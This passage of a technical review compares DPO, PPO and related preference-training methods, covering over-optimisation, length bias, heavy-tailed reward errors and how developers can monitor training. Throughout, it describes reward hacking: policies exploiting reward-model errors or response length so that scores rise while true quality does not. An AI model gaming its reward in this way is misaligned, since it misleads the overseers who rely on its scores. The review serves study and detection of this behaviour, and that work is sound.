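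Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The match shows that offline methods have a similar peak and decline, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same. In RLHF, the policy learns to produce responses that a separate reward model scores too highly. In DPO, probability can shift to responses that don't appear in the loss, and the policy can also exaggerate features that happened to distinguish the preferred responses in the data.

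### Length

Length is the best-known of these features. People often prefer longer answers, partly because they contain more information, and a model can learn to favour length itself. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which responses grew longer throughout DPO training, even after their quality stopped improving.

To measure this, they generated responses to new prompts with each policy and tested how well length alone predicted the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it also explained more when $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that fits the labels.

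A large $\beta$ may therefore limit how much a policy changes without making the change useful, since much of the small change it allows may be in response length.

Correcting for length didn't solve the problem either. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its win rate improved once they adjusted for length, but the policy still over-optimised, possibly more than before, and it did worse than ordinary DPO when the KL divergence was small. Raheja and Pochhi describe another approach, SimPO, which removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, so a response can't gain simply by having more tokens. However, a policy can still exaggerate other features, such as confident wording or heavy formatting.

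### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the reward model overrates a response by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy behaves like the reference except that it gives one of these overrated responses with probability $10/t$. Its average learned reward rises by at least 10 for any $t$, although the responses are of ordinary quality. The table compares this policy's KL divergence with its value under a light tail, where errors above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$.

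| Error $t$ | How often the new policy exploits it | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward with almost no KL divergence by exploiting larger errors less often. Users would notice almost no difference, since the policy is nearly identical to the reference. Training would appear to have succeeded, but true quality would not have improved. If the errors have a light tail, the same extra reward always requires some minimum KL divergence.

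Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit, provided that true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Their tests suggest that current reward models have light tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13, yet it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist.

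If the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depended on true quality, and their example shows that a little dependence is enough. Suppose true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact except on mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, where its error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Very high scores are then far more likely to come from a large positive error on a mediocre response than from high true quality. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore drives true quality back to the average, although every error is light-tailed and the reward model has no overall bias.

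The theorem shows that a bad policy with a small KL divergence exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. In the first row of the table, the reference policy produces the overrated responses one time in a billion, so a policy learning from its own samples might never encounter one. A bounded reward also prevents the problem, but it can introduce another if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, clipping a trading system's rewards can give a ruinous loss the same reward as a large one, so the system would not learn to prefer the smaller loss.

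DPO's implicit reward can't fail in this way. The quantity $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ is the trained policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's, so it always averages 1 over the reference policy's responses. The probability that the reference policy produces a response with an implicit reward above $t$ is therefore at most $e^{-t/\beta}$, so the implicit reward has a light upper tail. DPO can still favour bad responses, but it can't give them a huge average implicit reward without a large KL divergence from the reference policy.

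### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how uncertain a learned reward is. They use the average probability ratio,

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which equals one plus the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared reward error on the reference's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the new policy's responses to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\varepsilon}$.

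In the earlier example of a response that the reference gives one time in a million and the reward model overrates by 10, $\varepsilon$ was 0.0001. A policy that gives this response half the time has an average error of 5. Its KL divergence is about 6.2, but its $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is about 250,000, and $\sqrt{250{,}000 \times 0.0001} = 5$, which matches the average error. $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is also large for the heavy-tailed policies in the table. As $t$ goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, their KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ grows from about 100,000 to 100 million.

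Huang and colleagues therefore add a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL penalty. If the objective subtracts $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ as well as $\beta$ times the KL divergence, setting its derivative to zero gives, with $z = \pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$,

$$r(y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as it does in DPO. The resulting method, $\chi^2$-preference optimization (χPO), is DPO with $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$, which changes one line of code. The KL term is needed because, with a $\chi^2$ penalty alone, the policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards then can't be recovered from it.

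The new formula behaves much like the old one for responses that become less likely, because $z$ is small, but it limits increases in probability much more tightly. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the extra penalty lowers the limit on how much a response's probability can grow from a factor of about 485 million to about 18.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of labels χPO needs to match any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover the worst-covered policy in the class. The trained policy should therefore never be much worse than the reference policy. They also prove that a popular alternative, which adds a term to DPO to raise the likelihood of the reference policy's responses, lacks this guarantee for realistic policy classes.

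The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for general preferences. Their analysis concerns errors from limited data, so it doesn't cover training that stops before reaching the optimum.

Like DPO's loss, the χPO loss still allows a tabular policy to move probability from two equally good responses to one that never appears in the data. Protection therefore has to come partly from restricting which policies training may consider. The stronger penalty can also hold back good responses that are rare under the reference policy. If an excellent response has a reference probability of one in 10,000, a limit of 18 times that probability would keep it below 0.2%.

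### Can caution in offline training backfire?

Developers often run DPO first and then continue with online training against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious DPO stage, with a large $\beta$, makes reward hacking worse in the online stage, even though it should leave the policy where the reward model is reliable.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each policy online on school maths problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy reward, and compared this score with the proportion of correct answers. They divided each measure by its starting value and defined the gap as the normalised proxy reward minus the normalised accuracy. They measured hacking by summing the positive gaps over training. The total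 was 31.1 for $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 for $\beta = 1.0$ and 145.8 for $\beta = 2.38$.

The apparent trend is based on only three points, and three unrelated numbers would fall into increasing order one time in six. An exact rank test with three points cannot produce the reported significance level of below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three random seeds in their protocol but report no repeated runs.

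The measure is also unreliable. The gap was negative most of the time, which by their definition means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy, the opposite of hacking, but they interpret it the other way round. For the smallest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value near zero. They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a policy that began with no correct answers and later got 36% right would produce a gap of about that size.

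Their explanation is that a large $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, leaving online training little to explore except the reward models' errors. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. Responses from the most cautious policy were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09, which is the best evidence for part of the explanation.

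The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage, because the penalty during online training also increased with $\beta$. The study therefore gives little reason to avoid a cautious offline stage. A fair test would use the same online penalty for every policy, repeat each run several times, and report the proxy score and accuracy separately.

A second 2026 experiment, reported in Fu and Xue's *TPMM-DPO*, found that performance declined over repeated rounds of DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them, and the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random. Performance, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano, peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

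Fu and Xue attribute the fall to noise that builds up because each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. They report that using the average of all earlier policies' parameters as the reference prevented the fall. However, random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, and two other explanations also predict a late decline. Replacing the reference weakens the KL penalty with each round, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. The policy may also have exploited differences between the reward model that labelled the data and the judge that scored the results.

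### What a developer can monitor

An explicit reward model can be tested before any policy trains against it. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test showed that a reward model often preferred harmful answers, although it did well on ordinary prompts. A developer can also pad good answers with empty sentences, or make wrong answers sound confident, and check whether the score rises.

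Developers can also compare scores from several reward models. Models trained on different samples of the data tend to give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to strange ones. Suppose three models give one response 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second has the higher average, 6, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score and choose the first. Sahoo and colleagues measured disagreement but trained on the average, so their policy wasn't penalised for responses on which the models disagreed. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. Ensembles can't eliminate it, because models trained on similar data may share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

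Developers can detect reward hacking during training by comparing the proxy score with an independent measure, such as human ratings or a reward model that the policy never trains against. The proxy score alone is a poor warning because it keeps rising after true quality has peaked. If the proxy score rises while the independent measure falls, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy. Online DPO allows the same checks when a reward model supplies its labels.

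Offline DPO provides similar-looking metrics, but they are less informative. Rafailov and colleagues compared the win rates of their policies with the training loss and with how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

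The implicit reward of the policy's own responses is also a poor warning of reward hacking. Its average is, by definition, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference, whether the responses get better or worse.

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rate first improved as the probability of preferred responses fell (an effect called likelihood displacement), then declined as that probability fell further. Stopping training at the first drop in probability would therefore have been too early.

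The most reliable check for DPO is to sample from the policy it trains. A developer can save the policy several times during the first pass over the data, have each version answer the same new prompts, and track the KL divergence, the length of the answers and an outside judge's ratings. Checking only at the end of the pass could miss a peak a quarter of the way through. The developer could also train an explicit reward model on part of the preference data and use it only for monitoring. This gives up some of DPO's simplicity but still avoids reinforcement learning, and because the policy never trains against the reward model, training doesn't directly reward exploiting that model's errors.

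## Comparisons of complete training pipelines

A developer choosing between DPO and RLHF mostly wants to know which will produce the better policy. Researchers can test this directly by running both pipelines and comparing the resulting policies. But the pipelines usually differ in more than their loss, so it is hard to tell why one policy is better.

In the first comparison of DPO with PPO, by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Shi and colleagues suspect that a weak reward model limited PPO's performance. If they are right, DPO was the better choice for anyone with that reward model, but PPO might have done better with a stronger one.

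### Dialogue and safety

By early 2024, PPO had produced the best-known chatbots, but DPO was ahead on many academic benchmarks. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tried to explain why. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO, offline DPO and online DPO, using a learned reward model to label the online pairs. When GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and offline DPO, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over online DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

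They also trained the model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response in a pair as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table gives scores from evaluation models not used in training. A helpfulness score of zero matches Beaver, an earlier model trained for safety.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
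|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| Offline DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| Offline DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Online DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

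Offline DPO's safety rate ranged from 55% to 96%, depending on the starting model and on which pairs the researchers kept. Fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset helped because it made the reference model more likely to write responses like those in the pairs, which is consistent with the coverage argument. Removing the pairs of two safe responses made the policy safer but much less helpful, since only those pairs had labels based on helpfulness.

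PPO did well without any of this preparation. Online DPO had the highest safety rate, but PPO was almost as safe and much more helpful. Xu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they claim in their abstract that PPO surpassed the other methods in every case.

### The same labels for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods under tighter controls. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs as DPO. Across five preference datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with a lead of 0.1 to 1.2 points on each dataset.

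The average combines very different results for different skills. PPO was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.3 points better on safety, while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. More than half of PPO's lead on coding came from DPO making the model worse. The starting model scored 45.1, and the averages after training were 46.4 for PPO and 43.5 for DPO. PPO's lead on safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Part of PPO's advantage may therefore be that it does less damage when the data are poor.

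Ivison and colleagues also changed the other parts of the pipeline. The starting model's average score was 56.8.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| From DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| From a 13-billion- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| From general prompts to a mixture with more maths and code | 62.8 to 62.4 |

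The effect of the data looks especially large because it is the gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets. Even so, a small change to the best dataset, UltraFeedback, mattered as much as the average effect of the algorithm. UltraFeedback scores each response both overall and on separate qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the winners by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised the result by 0.7 points with the same number of pairs. Dataset size mattered less, as HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, did as well as HH-RLHF, with about 159,000.

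Better reward models improved PPO training less than their test results suggested. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, the 70-billion-parameter reward model improved the average score by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. Under PPO, the larger model added only 0.6 points, mostly by raising accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it performed slightly worse.

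PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled responses. Training with the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. The extra prompts help only if the reward model can accurately score responses to them. The smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from outside that dataset.

The ranking of the methods was the same with a newer starting model, Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

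PPO's lead in these 2024 studies combines the effects of its loss and its fresh samples. When Lanchantin and colleagues later separated the two, fresh samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that online DPO consistently beat offline DPO. Much of the advantage credited to PPO in 2024 may therefore have come from training on the policy's own responses. However, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, still cites an older GPT-4 comparison of PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF and advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

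### Direct methods tuned alike

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss, usually with results that favour the new loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight direct methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. The researchers trained the same fine-tuned model offline on the same preference pairs with each method, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method.

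When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to summarize forum posts, seven of the eight methods produced summaries that beat those in the dataset in 90% to 93% of comparisons. The eighth, ASFT, had a win rate of 87%. Before preference training, the model's win rate was only 36%, so training on preferences mattered far more than the choice of loss.

Differences were larger when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback. A *pairwise* loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. A *pointwise* loss separately raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The four pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise methods won between 13.5% and 17.3%. Pairwise methods also did better with Mistral 7B, but there was no clear difference between the two groups with the 3-billion-parameter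 Llama model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a network's capacity. These losses keep pushing scores up and down even for pairs the model already ranks correctly, which can shift all the scores for a prompt without changing their order. They argue that this makes little difference on easy tasks, where the network has spare capacity, and on very hard tasks, where every method performs poorly. The explanation fits their results, but "easy" and "hard" are difficult to define before seeing how the methods perform.

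Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. ASFT originally had no $\beta$. When the researchers added one and tuned it, its win rate on the summaries rose by 43 points. ORPO, another of the eight, originally combined fine-tuning on good responses with preference training. Running these as separate stages raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4% in that experiment.

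*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school maths problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO, and no variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other variants may still differ from DPO in quality. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher, but its p-value was 0.013 and the correction required a value below 0.0026.

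SimPO's poor result may partly reflect Li's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5. With these values, the weight on a pair falls to one half only when the preferred response's tokens are, on average, about 148 times as probable as the rejected response's. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for each model, and on Mistral 7B it had the highest Arena-Hard score of the eight methods.

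### Rewards checked by a program

A program can supply the reward for some tasks, for example by running tests on code or checking the final answer to a maths problem. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no reward model, so the policy has no reward-model errors to exploit, although it may still exploit gaps in the tests. A method that does well with such a reward may do worse with one learned from preferences.

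The equivalence between DPO and RLHF doesn't carry over directly to tasks where a checker marks answers right or wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the correct answer will win 73% of comparisons, but the checker's labels favor it every time. When the labels are unanimous, DPO's objective puts no limit on the margin between the two answers, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty still has a finite optimum.

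Xu and colleagues' strongest results for PPO came from programming tasks with this kind of reward. On APPS, they gave each model five attempts at each problem. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after fine-tuning, 34.2% after online DPO and 44.4% after PPO. On the hardest problems, the figures were 3.9%, 3.7% and 9.1%. PPO's advantage depended on model size, and the 7-billion-parameter version did no better after PPO than before it.

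On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while online DPO lowered it to 3.2% and offline DPO to zero. The policy trained with offline DPO wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

DPO doesn't always fail when a program computes the reward. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO was as accurate as GRPO on maths problems. One possible reason DPO did worse in Xu and colleagues' experiments is that some of the preferred programs didn't come from the model. When none of the model's five attempts at an APPS problem was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. This trained the policy to prefer programs it might never write over its own, which could cause likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

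Li's comparison also used problems with checkable answers. The direct methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and the online method was a version of GRPO. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems for two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
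| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 58.0% | Not tested |

Online reinforcement learning was best for the smaller model, but Li didn't test it on the larger one, where the ranking of the other methods reversed. Li ran online reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, so the two methods weren't optimising the same objective.

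Some of these gains may have come from learning the expected answer format. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the grader required one format and 62.9% when the grader was more flexible. The gains also didn't transfer to harder problems. For the smallest model in the table, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

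### Tuning, computation and judges

Poor tuning can make a good method look useless. With a small batch size and basic settings, Xu and colleagues' PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half of what the model had solved before PPO. Three changes raised this to 44.4%:

- They normalised the advantages, which measure how much better than expected each response scored.
- They updated the policy on larger batches of responses.
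- They let the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy.

The same changes made little difference for dialogue. On HH-RLHF, an independent reward model scored PPO's answers at an average of 0.706 with the basic settings and 0.718 with all three changes, compared with 0.611 for offline DPO. With only the basic settings, PPO therefore beat DPO at dialogue but severely degraded a programming model.

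Repeated runs can also understate random variation. Li found that a software fault had made supposedly independent runs of the direct methods identical. After Li fixed it, DPO's accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model varied by about two points between runs.

Methods trained on the same labels can use different amounts of computation. PPO needed more than DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, and Li's reinforcement learning runs used two processors each, while the direct methods used one. A developer who chose DPO could use the savings to train a larger policy or to generate and label more pairs, so PPO's 0.7-point lead doesn't show that PPO is the better use of a fixed budget.

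The choice of judge can also bias the comparison toward one method. Lambert notes that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and text that resembles its own. If AI judges with the same biases label the training data and score the final policies, a method can win by fitting those biases more closely. Length-adjusted win rates correct for only part of this.

Ivison and colleagues found that as PPO training continued, scores kept improving on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, but got worse on GSM8K and IFEval, which use automatic checks. A comparison that stopped training at a different point, or used only one kind of benchmark, could have reached a different conclusion about PPO.

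### Where developers use DPO

Developers don't have to choose between DPO and reinforcement learning, because they can run one after the other. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes how four families of open models used DPO in 2025:

| Model | Date | How developers used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July | On reasoning traces (written working), after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
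| LFM2 | November | With length-normalised scores and semi-online data, before a final stage of RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 | December | With a related classification loss in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model |

The developers of these models also disagreed about which responses to use in the preference pairs. Work on Tülu 3 in 2024 suggested that some should come from the model being trained, so that DPO adjusts text the model might write. SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 instead paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a tiny one. The argument for this approach, called *delta learning*, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Pairs of excellent responses barely helped in Tang and colleagues' offline experiments, which is compatible with both views. Those responses didn't come from the starting policy and may also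 have been too similar in quality.

Cost is another reason to choose DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an AI agent to carry out research tasks, where online reinforcement learning would require many expensive interactions. A fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. The developers then trained the agent with DPO on about 21,000 of the resulting preference pairs.

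Lambert argues that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. In his view, most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He thinks DPO works especially well when the training data come from many different teacher models, and he still recommends it as the starting point for most practitioners. He presents his account of DPO's current role as hypotheses. Comparing the recipes can't test them, because the recipes differ in their starting models, data and budgets as well as their losses.

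Lambert also says that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Ivison and colleagues' results support his claim about the data, although he co-authored that study. Gorbatovski and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion about the choice among direct losses, but they didn't test reinforcement learning.
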